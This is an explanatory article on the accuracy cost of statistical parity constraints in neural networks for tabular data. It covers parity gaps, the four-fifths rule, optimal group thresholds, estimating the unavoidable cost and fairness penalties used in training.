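# The accuracy cost of statistical parity constraints in neural networks for tabular data

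## Statistical parity and neural classifiers for tabular data

Statistical parity is a fairness criterion for classifiers, which are models that sort cases into classes. A classifier satisfies it when it gives the same share of people in every demographic group a positive prediction, such as "will repay the loan". Banks, employers and public agencies keep much of their information about people as tabular data, with a row for each person and a column for each attribute. A model that learns from such a table to predict income or repayment often gives one group a higher rate of positive predictions. Developers can bring the groups' rates closer together, but this usually makes the model less accurate. The size of the loss depends on the table, the model and the developer's method.

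The protected attribute is the variable that defines the groups, such as sex or race. The label is what the classifier tries to predict, and in binary classification it is either positive (1) or negative (0).

### From a row to a decision

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain feed-forward neural network and the usual choice in studies of fairness on tabular data. It takes only numbers as input, so a developer first has to convert each row into a list of numbers. For a numerical column, the common method is to subtract the column's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If the mean age is 38 and the standard deviation is 12, an age of 50 becomes 1.0. One-hot encoding replaces a categorical column with several columns of zeros and ones, one per category. With the categories single, married and divorced, a divorced person becomes 0, 0, 1. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark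 of fairness methods for neural networks, prepares all its tables this way. One-hot encoding can greatly increase the number of inputs. One of the benchmark's census tables has eight numerical columns and one categorical column, which become 908 inputs to the network.

Each unit in the network's first layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and, in the most common design, replaces a negative result with zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs. The last layer produces one number, *z*, which the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts to a score between 0 and 1. The score is the model's estimated probability that the label is positive. The prediction is positive if the score is above a threshold, usually 0.5, and negative otherwise.

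The weights start out random. Training adjusts them on records with known labels, using a loss that is small when the score is close to the label. The standard loss is −log(score) for a positive record and −log(1 − score) for a negative one, so a positive record has a loss of about 0.1 if its score is 0.9 and about 2.3 if its score is 0.1. The training algorithm averages the loss over many records, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats. This is what "minimising prediction error" means here. The loss contains no term for groups, and a network trained this way is the unconstrained model. If one group has more positive labels than another, the network usually fits the data partly by giving that group higher scores.

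Deleting the protected attribute from the table seldom helps much, because other columns together often reveal it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) refers to this as redundant encodings. A classifier is group-aware if it receives the protected attribute when it makes a prediction, and group-blind if it does not. Either kind can have very unequal rates across groups.

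### The parity gap and the 80% rule

Statistical parity requires P(ŷ = 1 | group A) = P(ŷ = 1 | group B), where ŷ is the prediction. Many papers call it demographic parity, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists "equal acceptance rate" and "benchmarking" among its other names. The same paper explains that, under parity, knowing that someone received a positive prediction gives no information about that person's group.

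Suppose a lender's model has ruled on 200 applicants, and suppose we also know who would in fact repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 120 | 80 |
| Would repay | 60 | 20 |
| Approved | 60 | 28 |
| Approved and would repay | 48 | 16 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 35% |

The parity gap is the difference between the approval rates, 50 − 35 = 15 percentage points. The ratio form divides the lower rate by the higher, 35/50 = 0.70. The two can give different impressions. For example, rates of 4% and 2% are only 2 points apart, but their ratio is 0.50. A third measure, the soft gap, is the difference between the groups' mean scores. Training can reduce the soft gap directly because mean scores change smoothly with the weights, whereas a decision changes only when a score crosses the threshold.

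The ratio comes from American employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (1978), or EEOC, laid down in its guidelines on employee selection that federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. At 0.70 the lender's model would fail this 80% rule, if the rule applied to loans. Four more approvals in group B would bring the ratio to exactly 0.80 and satisfy it, with a gap of 10 points still in place. The guidelines make exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference may count if it is significant statistically and practically, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. (For the 200 applicants, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time.)

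In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) turned the four-fifths rule into a formal test for data and classifiers. Raghavan and Kim (2026) observe that computer scientists now often cite it as a measure of legal compliance, which is a mistake, or at least a large simplification. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) explains that a plaintiff needs a relevant comparison population, a suitable statistical test and a causal link just to establish an initial case, which the defendant can then contest.

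The rule's official standing is also in doubt. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC plans to rescind them, with final action projected for November 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. For a model developer, 0.8 is therefore best treated as a convention, though Title VII's own disparate impact provisions would remain and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce them.

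### Criteria that take the label into account

Statistical parity compares groups by their predictions alone, but much of the evidence on fairness and accuracy concerns two criteria from Hardt and colleagues that also use the true label. Equal opportunity requires the true-positive rate, the share of truly positive people who receive a positive prediction, to be the same in every group. Equalized odds also requires the false-positive rate, the share of truly negative people who receive a positive prediction, to be the same in every group.

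The lender's model satisfies both. It approves 80% of those who would repay in each group (48 of 60 and 16 of 20) and 20% of those who would not (12 of 60 in both). It still has a parity gap of 15 points, and the reason is the base rate, the share of positive labels in a group, which is 50% in group A and 25% in group B. A group's rate of positive predictions is

TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate),

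where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If these are equal across groups, subtracting one group's expression from the other's leaves

parity gap = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates,

which here is 0.6 × 25 = 15 points. So a classifier can satisfy parity and equalized odds together only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, in which case its predictions carry no information about the label. It also follows that, among models with equalized odds, the more informative ones have the larger parity gaps. A low cost reported for equalized odds is therefore poor evidence of a low cost for parity.

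### Why anyone would want parity, and the main objection

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) acknowledge in *Fairness Through Awareness* that statistical parity seems desirable because it equalizes outcomes between groups. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes parity as suitable when a regulation or standard requires it, or when flawed or biased measurement makes the label unreliable.

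The main objection to statistical parity is that base rates may really differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues point out that if the label is correlated with the protected attribute, parity rules out even the perfect predictor. For example, if 50% of group A and 25% of group B would repay a loan, a lender who predicted repayment perfectly would approve the groups at those rates and violate parity by 25 percentage points. The argument is valid, but it depends on the assumption that the recorded label is the right thing to predict, and someone who wants parity because the labels are biased will reject that assumption.

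Dwork and colleagues also argue that parity is too weak, since a classifier can satisfy it and still be grossly unfair to individuals. Our lender could reach parity by keeping the 60 approvals in group A and approving 40 randomly chosen people from group B, about 10 of whom would repay. Hardt and colleagues note that something similar can happen without ill intent when a model has little training data on one group.

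### Utility

Utility is predictive performance, which most studies measure as accuracy, the share of correct predictions. The lender's model predicts correctly for 160 of 200 applicants, so its accuracy is 80%.

Accuracy misleads when one label is much more common than the other. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) uses US census data to build a task called ACSMobility, in which a model predicts whether a young adult lived at the same address a year earlier. Most did, so a constant predictor, which gives everyone the same answer, is right 73.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a simple linear model, reaches 73.7%, and gradient-boosted decision trees, a much stronger method, reach 75.7%. A constant predictor also satisfies statistical parity, as *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) points out. A constraint that made the boosted trees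 give everyone the same answer would therefore achieve parity and lower accuracy by only 2.1 points, but the model would be useless because it could no longer distinguish people who had moved from those who had stayed.

Balanced accuracy guards against this. It is the average of the accuracy on truly positive records and the accuracy on truly negative ones, so any constant predictor scores 50%. AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn positive record has a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, the AUC of a model's scores stays the same when a developer reaches parity by moving thresholds, so it can't measure any accuracy lost by doing so.

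### The frontier and where to intervene

Every possible classifier for a task can be plotted as a point, with its parity gap on the horizontal axis and its utility on the vertical. The frontier is the upper edge of these points, the highest utility attainable at each size of gap. The parity cost is the utility lost, in percentage points, when the gap is reduced to a stated level. For the lender with perfect knowledge, the frontier starts at 100% accuracy with a gap of 25 points. The lender can narrow the gap with the fewest errors by approving people in group B who will default, since group B is smaller and each such error closes more of the gap than wrongly refusing someone in group A. Twelve of these errors reduce the gap to 10 points and accuracy to 94%, and twenty eliminate the gap and reduce accuracy to 90%. On any task, a constant predictor has no parity gap, so the frontier at zero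 gap is never below that predictor's utility.

Nobody observes the frontier of a real task. Han and colleagues, like most experimenters, plot the gaps and utilities that particular methods achieve. These points can lie well below the frontier if the method is poor or the training went badly. Sampling noise aside, a measured loss is therefore an upper estimate of the necessary loss.

A developer can intervene in the data, the training or the decisions. Feldman and colleagues leave the labels in the data alone and alter the other columns until no classifier can reliably recover the protected attribute from them. Any model can then be trained on the repaired table. To intervene in training, a developer adds a penalty for some measure of disparity to the loss, so that training reduces prediction error and disparity together. The training records must then include the protected attribute, but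 the finished network doesn't need it as an input. Post-processing changes only the decisions of a trained model, for example by using a threshold of 0.5 for group A and 0.4 for group B. Hardt and colleagues developed it for equal opportunity and equalized odds. It also works for parity, but the decision-maker has to know each person's group when making the decision.

### The standard datasets

Adult is the most widely used of the common benchmarks. It holds 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Groups are usually defined by sex or race. Ding and colleagues found that this threshold was at the 76th percentile of American incomes in 1994 but at the 89th among women. COMPAS is named after a risk-assessment tool used in US courts, and the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The version in Han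 and colleagues' benchmark has 6,172 records, with groups defined by sex and race. A positive prediction is unfavorable here, so the group that receives more of them is the disadvantaged one. German Credit has 1,000 records of borrowers with good or bad credit, with groups defined by sex and age. It is so small that the measured gap varies widely between random splits.

Ding and colleagues proposed five tasks from the American Community Survey (ACS) as replacements for Adult. All of them include age, race and sex. The sizes below are for the whole United States in 2018.

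| Task | Positive label | People included | Records | Accuracy of a constant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Over 16, working, income of at least $100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Has public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% |
| ACSMobility | Same address a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% |
| ACSEmployment | Employed | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% |
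| ACSTravelTime | Commute over 20 minutes | Over 16, employed | 1,466,648 | 56.3% |

These tasks are still in use. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) evaluates a newer kind of model, the tabular foundation model, on all five. This is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, that has already been trained on many tables and predicts on a new one from labelled examples, without retraining. Studies can use different versions of the same task, so readers need to check which one was used. Han and colleagues' ACSIncome has 195,665 records, about an eighth of the national file, and *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) reports 2.3 million rows for ACSEmployment, while Ding and colleagues report 3.2 million.

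## Estimating the unavoidable cost from the data

When a parity constraint lowers a network's accuracy, part of the loss may be unavoidable because even the best possible classifier would incur it. This unavoidable loss depends on the sizes of the groups and the true scores of the records in them, not on the network. A record's true score, *s*, is the actual probability that its label is positive, given its row in the table and its group. A network's scores are estimates of *s*.

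The classifiers in this section are group-aware. A group-aware classifier can always ignore the protected attribute, so the highest accuracy it can reach at a given gap is also an upper limit for group-blind classifiers.

### The price of a changed decision

Take 100 people with a true score of 0.55. A classifier that accepts them all makes about 45 errors, and one that refuses them all makes about 55. Accepting is better, but only by 10 errors in 100. In general a positive prediction is wrong with probability 1 − s and a negative one with probability s. The most accurate rule therefore accepts everyone whose score is above 1/2, and its error rate is the average of min(s, 1 − s). Reversing one of its decisions adds

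|s − (1 − s)| = |2s − 1|

to the expected number of errors. That is 0.02 at a score of 0.51, 0.1 at 0.55 and 0.8 at 0.9. Someone who has to reverse some decisions should begin with the records closest to 1/2, where the classifier was nearly guessing anyway.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, gave an early version of this account. They express the loss as the average distance between the score and the original threshold, taken over the records whose decisions change. Their threshold *c* can vary to reflect unequal harm from false positives and false negatives. At c = 1/2, the loss for each changed decision is |s − 1/2|, half the value given above, because their measure gives each error a weight of one half. They also stress that the trade-off they measure is inherent in the problem, whatever technique is used.

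### The optimal thresholds

Let group 1 be the group with the higher rate of positive predictions and group 0 the other, let p₁ and p₀ be their shares of the population, and let s be a person's probability of having a positive label. Among *n* people, changing one group 1 member's prediction from positive to negative lowers that group's rate by 1/(np₁) and expected accuracy by (2s − 1)/n, so the accuracy lost per unit of gap closed is p₁(2s − 1). Changing one group 0 member's prediction from negative to positive also closes the gap, with a loss of p₀(1 − 2s) per unit.

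A developer who wants to lose as little accuracy as possible always makes the cheapest change left in either group. When the gap is small enough and the developer stops, the last change in group 1 and the last change in group 0 have the same price, *t*. If T₁ and T₀ are the scores at which the changes stopped, then

p₁(2T₁ − 1) = t and p₀(1 − 2T₀) = t.

Solving for the thresholds gives T₁ = 1/2 + t/(2p₁) and T₀ = 1/2 − t/(2p₀), or in one line

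T_a(t) = 1/2 + (2a − 1)t/(2p_a),

where *a* is 1 or 0 and the factor 2a − 1 only supplies the plus or minus sign. The number *t* has a direct meaning. It is the accuracy, in points, that the next point of gap would cost.

The group's share is in the denominator, so the smaller group's threshold moves further, four times as far when the shares are 80% and 20%. As with the lender in the previous section, each changed decision in the smaller group closes more of the gap, so it is worth reversing decisions there whose probabilities are further from 1/2.

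This argument compares only changes to single decisions. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that no other rule does better, including rules that randomise. They start from the fact that the error rate and the parity gap are both linear in the classifier's decisions. Each is a weighted sum over records, in which a positive prediction contributes 1 − 2s to the error and (2a − 1)/p_a to the gap. Maximising one such sum while limiting another is an old problem in statistics. The Neyman-Pearson lemma solves it for hypothesis tests, where the aim is to detect as many real effects as possible at a fixed rate of false alarms. Applied here, the lemma gives the rule "accept if 2s − 1 is greater than t(2a − 1)/p_a", which rearranges to the thresholds above. (In the corollary where Zeng and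 colleagues print the rule for parity, the 2 in the denominator is missing. Their general theorem has it.)

They also prove that as *t* rises from zero, the difference between group 1's rate and group 0's never grows and the error rate never falls. The best *t* is therefore the smallest one that brings the gap within the limit, and a developer can find it by searching over *t* alone. With more than two groups, each group has its own parameter t_a and a threshold of 1/2 + t_a/(2p_a), and under exact parity the t_a values sum to zero. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives threshold corrections for several protected attributes at once.

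If many records score exactly at a threshold, the classifier may have to accept only some of them, chosen at random, to reach the required rate.

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends the result to arbitrary utilities for the decision-maker and to a broad family of fairness measures. The frontier always consists of group-specific threshold rules, and its position depends on the population, the utilities and the fairness measure, not on the algorithm's design. Under some measures, though never under parity, the best rule accepts people with low scores ahead of people with high ones.

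### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B are equally large. True scores are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 in group A and between 0 and 0.8 in group B. Each group's base rate is its average score, which is 50% for A and 40% for B.

With both thresholds at 0.5, the classifier accepts 50% of group A and 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of group B, which leaves a parity gap of 12.5 points. Its accuracy is 75% in group A and 71.25% in group B, or 73.1% overall.

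Both shares are 1/2, so the optimal thresholds are 0.5 + t for group A and 0.5 − t for group B. The acceptance rates become

group A: 0.5 − t

group B: (0.3 + t)/0.8 = 0.375 + 1.25t.

The two groups' acceptance rates are equal when 2.25t = 0.125, so t = 0.056. The thresholds are then 0.556 and 0.444, and the classifier accepts 44.4% of each group.

The cost is the sum of |2s − 1| over the reversed decisions. In group A, these decisions have scores between 0.5 and 0.5 + t, and the integral of 2s − 1 over that range is t². In group B, the integral is the same but the scores are denser, so the result is t²/0.8 = 1.25t². Each group is half the population, so the total is 1.125t² = 0.0035, or 0.35 percentage points of accuracy.

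In a population of 100,000, the new thresholds reject about 2,780 people in group A who were previously accepted and accept about 3,470 in group B who were previously rejected. One person in sixteen gets a different decision, but the classifier makes only about 350 more errors, because nearly all the people affected had scores close to the original threshold.

### Why the last points of the gap cost most

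The table follows the same two groups as the developer closes the gap a quarter at a time.

| Parity gap left (points) | Threshold, group A | Threshold, group B | Accuracy | Parity cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 73.13% | 0 |
| 9.4 | 0.514 | 0.486 | 73.10% | 0.02 |
| 6.25 | 0.528 | 0.472 | 73.04% | 0.09 |
| 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.458 | 72.93% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 72.78% | 0.35 |

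The changes that lose the least accuracy per unit of gap closed come first, so *t*, the accuracy lost per unit, never falls as the gap closes. In this example, *t* rises in proportion to the part of the gap already closed, so the total loss grows with the square of that part. Closing half the gap therefore causes a quarter of the full loss, and closing the last quarter causes seven times as much loss as closing the first.

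The curve differs between populations, but it never bends the opposite way. Flipping a coin for each person to choose between any two classifiers on the frontier gives a mixture with the average of their accuracies and a gap no larger than the average of their gaps. The frontier is therefore never below the straight line between two of its points, so it is convex when plotted as error against gap. Menon and Williamson prove this formally, as do Zeng and colleagues. Menon and Williamson warn that their proof does not cover the ratio form of the gap, so a developer who follows the 80% rule can't count on the same shape.

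Because the accuracy loss is convex, a developer who can tolerate some disparity avoids much of the loss. In the example, a limit of 5 points lowers accuracy by 0.13 points, little more than a third of the loss under exact parity.

The parity cost is at most the smaller group's share multiplied by the unconstrained gap, because a developer can always close the gap by changing decisions in the smaller group alone, and each change adds at most one error. In the example, this bound is 0.5 × 12.5 = 6.25 points. The true figure is far lower because many people in both groups have scores near 1/2.

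### Base rates do not fix the cost

If the base rates stay at 50% and 40% but the columns in the table predict every label perfectly, each true score is either 0 or 1. The unconstrained classifier makes no errors and has a gap of 10 points. Reversing any of its decisions creates an error, so each point of gap removed lowers accuracy by half a point. The frontier is therefore a straight line, and exact parity lowers accuracy by 5 points, about fourteen times as much as before.

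At the other extreme, suppose the columns hold no information beyond the group, with everyone in group A scoring 0.5 and everyone in group B scoring 0.4. No rule is then more accurate than refusing everybody, which also satisfies parity.

| How well the columns predict the label | Unconstrained accuracy | Accuracy under parity | Parity cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 55% | 55% | 0 |
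| Partly (the uniform scores) | 73.1% | 72.8% | 0.35 |
| Perfectly | 100% | 95% | 5 |

The base rates are identical in all three rows. The row with the highest accuracy under parity also has the highest parity cost, so a low parity cost is not evidence of a good model.

In the best-known theorem on this trade-off, Zhao and Gordon (2019, *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*) prove that if a classifier satisfies parity, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates. To see why, suppose 40% of a group have positive labels and the classifier accepts 45%. It then wrongly accepts at least 5% of the group. So a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and its acceptance rate. Under parity, both groups have the same acceptance rate, and its distances from the two base rates add up to at least the difference between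 them. At least one group therefore has an error rate of half that difference or more. If the acceptance rates still differ, the two error rates add up to at least the base-rate difference minus the gap in acceptance rates.

This is a limit on total error, though it is easily mistaken for a limit on the accuracy lost to parity. With the uniform scores, the group error rates are 25% and 28.75% without any constraint. They already sum to 53.75 points, so a lower limit of 10 doesn't show whether parity would add any error. The theorem is informative when labels are almost perfectly predictable, because nearly all the error then comes from the constraint. Even then, it weights the two groups equally regardless of size, and Zhao and Gordon note that overall error can be small while a minority group's error is large.

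When labels are perfectly predictable and there are two groups, exact parity lowers the best achievable accuracy by the smaller group's share multiplied by the difference in base rates. For the lender with perfect knowledge, the loss is 0.4 × 25 = 10 percentage points, which matches the error count in the previous section.

### The general formula

Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, give a single expression that covers all these cases, along with any number of groups and classes. The lowest error rate that any group-aware classifier can reach with a gap of at most α is

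min Σ_a p_a · ½W₁(r_a, q_a), with |q_a − q_b| ≤ α for every pair of groups.

Here r_a is the distribution of true scores in group *a*, and q_a describes the classifier's decisions in that group. With two classes, q_a is the share of the group that the classifier accepts. The minimum is over all possible values of the q_a.

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. Imagine the scores of a group as sand spread along a line from 0 to 1. The classifier has to shovel all of it into two piles, a refusal pile at 0 and an acceptance pile at 1 that holds a share q_a of the sand. The distance is the least possible total of sand moved times distance moved. Sand at score *s* travels 1 − s to reach the acceptance pile, and 1 − s is also the probability that accepting such a person is an error. It travels *s* to the refusal pile, which is the probability that refusing is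 an error. The work of shovelling is therefore the error rate. (The factor ½ is there because Xian and colleagues write each score as a pair of probabilities, 1 − s and s, which counts every distance twice.)

Sending the sand nearest to 1 to the acceptance pile takes the least work, and this is a threshold rule. Exact parity requires the same *q* for every group. The barycentre of several distributions is a kind of average, the distribution that minimises the weighted sum of distances to them. The minimum error under parity is therefore the value of a Wasserstein barycentre problem in which the barycentre can only have sand at 0 and 1. In the worked example, the minimising *q* is 44.4%. The distances, including the factor ½, are 0.253 for group A and 0.291 for group B. Their average, 0.272, is the minimum error, which corresponds to an accuracy of 72.8%.

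The parity cost is this minimum minus the same sum when each group can choose its own q_a. If labels are perfectly predictable, all the probability mass is at 0 or 1, and each distance equals the difference between the group's base rate and *q*. Xian and colleagues point out that Zhao and Gordon had solved this case for two groups and two classes.

### When parity costs nothing

Parity does not lower the best achievable accuracy if the distribution of true scores is the same in every group, since the best rule for one group is then the best rule for all. This condition is much stronger than necessary. With two classes, parity leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged exactly when the same share of each group has a score above 1/2, where scores of exactly 1/2 may count on either side. Suppose half of group A have a score of 0.8 and half 0.4, while half of group B have 0.6 and half 0.2.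 The base rates are 60% and 40%, yet the most accurate classifier accepts half of each group and so already satisfies parity.

Xian and colleagues give an example that relies on ties. Everyone in one group has a score of 1 and everyone in the other has a score of exactly 1/2. Accepting everyone satisfies parity and is as accurate as any other rule.

Unless labels are perfectly predictable, however, equal base rates don't guarantee that parity can be reached without losing accuracy. In another of their examples, both groups have a base rate of one third. The columns predict the label perfectly in the first group and not at all in the second, where everyone's score is 1/3. The best classifier accepts a third of the first group and nobody in the second. The most accurate way to reach parity is to accept a random third of the second group, and each acceptance adds 1/3 of an error on average.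 If the groups are equally large, this lowers accuracy from 83.3% to 77.8%.

A constraint also doesn't reduce accuracy when the permitted gap is at least as large as the unconstrained classifier's gap. For group-blind classifiers, Menon and Williamson add that the constraint reduces accuracy less when the columns predict the protected attribute poorly.

### Estimating the floor

Nobody knows the true scores of a real population, but the formula doesn't require the true score of each person. Wilms and Heitz show that the distribution of scores within each group is enough to locate the frontier. A developer can estimate it from a trained model:

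1. Train the most accurate unconstrained model available, with the protected attribute among its inputs.
2. Score records that the model did not see in training, and check calibration in each group separately. Among members of a group with scores near 0.7, about 70% should have positive labels. If they do not, use some of these records to fit a correction from score to observed frequency, and set those records aside.
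3. Divide the remaining records at random into two halves. On the first, compute each group's share and the gap with both thresholds at 0.5. If the gap is above the target, search for the smallest *t* that meets it, between 0 and the smaller group's share. Try the middle of the range, compute the thresholds and the gap, keep the half of the range that contains the answer, and repeat.
4. Apply the thresholds to the second half. The average of min(s, 1 − s) estimates the unconstrained error. The average of |2s − 1| over reversed decisions, with every other record counted as zero, estimates the parity cost. Report the gap on this half too, since it will differ a little from the target.
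5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other targets to trace the frontier, and on random resamples of the records to see how much the estimates vary.

The use of separate samples follows *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* by Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026). Their estimator needs only a score and a group for each record. They prove that the estimates converge on the true values as the number of records grows, if the scores are the true ones. They also give an upper bound on the average error in the thresholds, which is larger for small groups. For a group with a 10% share and t = 0.05, the bound is about 0.015 with 10,000 records and 0.06 with 1,000.

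This procedure uses labels only for calibration, which makes it more precise than comparing two measured accuracies. Suppose the developer in the worked example has 2,000 test records, half from each group, and counts how many labels each pair of thresholds gets right. The true difference is 0.35 points, but the standard error of the measured difference is about 0.56 points, so the constrained classifier will often appear more accurate. Averaging |2s − 1| over the same reversed decisions instead gives a standard error of about 0.04, or about 0.13 if the thresholds must also be estimated from those records.

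A real classifier will usually lose slightly more accuracy than the unavoidable minimum, even if its developer makes no mistakes. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) studies the best accuracy that any method can guarantee with a finite training set. When the constraint is strict enough to move the thresholds, estimating them can add to the loss that would remain with unlimited data.

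The serious weakness is the quality of the scores. Xian and colleagues prove that if a developer computes optimal thresholds from imperfect scores, the resulting error exceeds the true minimum by at most the average distance between the estimated and true class probabilities. With two classes, this distance is twice the average error in the score. Scores that are off by 0.02 on average could therefore raise the error by up to 4 points, more than ten times the parity cost in the worked example. The developer can't rule out this worst case by calculation, because the true scores are unknown.

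Step 2 is meant to catch miscalibration, which biases the estimated cost. An overconfident model makes the estimate too high because it pushes scores towards 0 and 1, so close calls seem rarer than they are. In the extreme, if the model in the worked example rounded every score to 0 or 1, the procedure would report a cost of 6.25 points instead of 0.35. An underconfident model makes the estimate too low. If it placed every score half as far from 1/2, the procedure would report 0.17 points.

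A model can be calibrated and still miss useful information in the columns. In the worked example, a model that gave everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated, and the procedure would estimate a parity cost of zero. The estimate can also be too high. If two equally large groups have base rates of 60% and 40% and the true parity cost is zero, a model that knew only each person's group would give calibrated scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and the estimated cost would be 10 points. Calibrated scores give the developer the cost for the best classifier that uses those scores and the group. For a weak model, this may be far from the cost for the best classifier that uses the whole table.

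Sharma and colleagues tested their estimator with imperfect scores by fitting a logistic regression to Adult. At each gap, the estimated minimum error was below the errors of the fairness algorithms they compared. An estimate from an overconfident model would also pass this test, because overconfidence makes the minimum error look too low. A more demanding check is to repeat the procedure with stronger models and additional columns. If the unconstrained error keeps falling or the parity cost keeps changing, the estimate is not yet stable, and the developer should report the range.

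## Training a network under a parity constraint

A developer who has estimated the unavoidable cost still needs a network that comes close to it. In symbols, each step of ordinary training is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

Here θ is the set of network weights, and L is the average prediction loss on a batch of records. The gradient ∇L is the rate at which L changes with each weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The methods below change this step so that it also reduces some measure of disparity.

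### Why training cannot use the parity gap itself

Suppose a small change in the weights raises an applicant's score from 0.47 to 0.48. The decision stays negative, so the parity gap stays the same. If the score crosses 0.5, the decision flips and the gap jumps. The gap's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the training algorithm can't use it to determine how to adjust the weights. Like most methods, *FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023), which introduces a library of fairness penalties, avoids this problem by replacing each decision with the score it is based on. This turns the parity gap into the soft gap.

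### A penalty on the soft gap

The simplest method adds the soft gap to the loss. If m₁ and m₀ are the groups' mean scores, the update is

θ ← θ − η∇(L + λ|m₁ − m₀|).

The developer chooses the penalty weight λ before training. At λ = 0, training produces the unconstrained model. At λ = 1, a soft gap of 10 points adds 0.1 to the loss.

In one idealised case, λ has an exact meaning. Take a group-aware network that is flexible enough to give every record whatever score minimises the objective. Let *s* be a record's true score, ŝ the network's score and p_a the share of the record's group. Raising the network's last output, *z*, for that record changes the objective at a rate proportional to

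(ŝ − s) ± λŝ(1 − ŝ)/p_a,

with a plus sign in group 1, whose mean score is higher, and a minus sign in group 0. At the minimum this rate is zero. A record on the decision threshold has ŝ = 1/2, so its true score must be 1/2 ± λ/(4p_a). These are the optimal thresholds from the previous section, with t = λ/2. The penalty therefore puts such a network on the frontier, and λ is twice the accuracy that the next point of gap would cost.

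Choosing λ by the soft gap alone can still put the network at the wrong point on the frontier. In the earlier example, with two equal groups whose true scores are uniform up to 1 and up to 0.8, exact parity requires λ = 0.11, but the soft gap there is still 2.1 points. A developer who watches only the soft gap will raise λ to 0.14 to bring it to zero. The thresholds are then 0.57 and 0.43, and the network accepts 43% of group A and 46% of group B, a 3-point gap now in favor of group B. The parity cost has risen from 0.35 points at exact parity to 0.55.

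Buyl and colleagues use a relative version of the penalty. For each group they compute

v_a = |m_a/m − 1|,

where *m* is the mean score of everyone. Dividing by *m* prevents the network from shrinking the penalty merely by lowering all scores in proportion. With equal groups and mean scores of 0.5 and 0.4, each v_a is 0.11. The penalty is then a norm of these values, such as their sum, or a smooth approximation to the largest. Buyl and colleagues place FNNC, an earlier neural-network method by Padala and Gujar, in the norm family.

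These penalties push all the scores in a group in the same direction, regardless of which changes would do the least damage. Buyl and colleagues therefore also offer projection penalties. At each step, an inner routine holds the network fixed and finds the nearest set of scores with equal group means. The training algorithm then holds that set fixed and adjusts the network to bring its scores closer to it. In their experiments, ten iterations of the inner routine were enough, and the projection penalties gave better trade-offs for parity than the simpler penalties.

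### When a zero soft gap hides a parity gap

Two groups of four records show how far apart the two measures can be.

| | Scores | Mean score | Positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 of 4 |
| Group B | 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 of 4 |

The soft gap is zero, but the parity gap is 25 points. One very high score in group B offsets three low ones in the mean but counts as only one acceptance. A penalty on the soft gap would have no further effect here.

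The problem is worse when a method averages the raw output *z*, which has no upper limit. Suppose all four members of one group have z = 0.25 and the four members of the other have values of 4, −1, −1 and −1. Both means are 0.25, but the network accepts everyone in the first group and only a quarter of the second.

Substitutes of this kind are called relaxations. Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020) showed in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that a model can satisfy many existing relaxations and still be "surprisingly unfair". One of their examples compares the true parity gap of three linear classifiers with a linear relaxation from *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015), whose method was designed for logistic regression and support vector machines. Lohaus and colleagues propose a strongly convex formulation instead, with theoretical guarantees on the fairness of the solution.

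For a neural network, the usual remedy is a smooth function that looks more like a threshold. One option is to multiply *z* by a constant before converting it to a score. With a constant of 10, the scores of 0.6 and 0.4 in the table become 0.98 and 0.02, and the soft gap becomes 24 points, close to the true 25. A steeper function measures the gap more accurately, but the penalty can move fewer records because the function is flatter away from the threshold. With a constant of 10, it is almost flat there, so the penalty has hardly any effect on the record with a score of 0.9.

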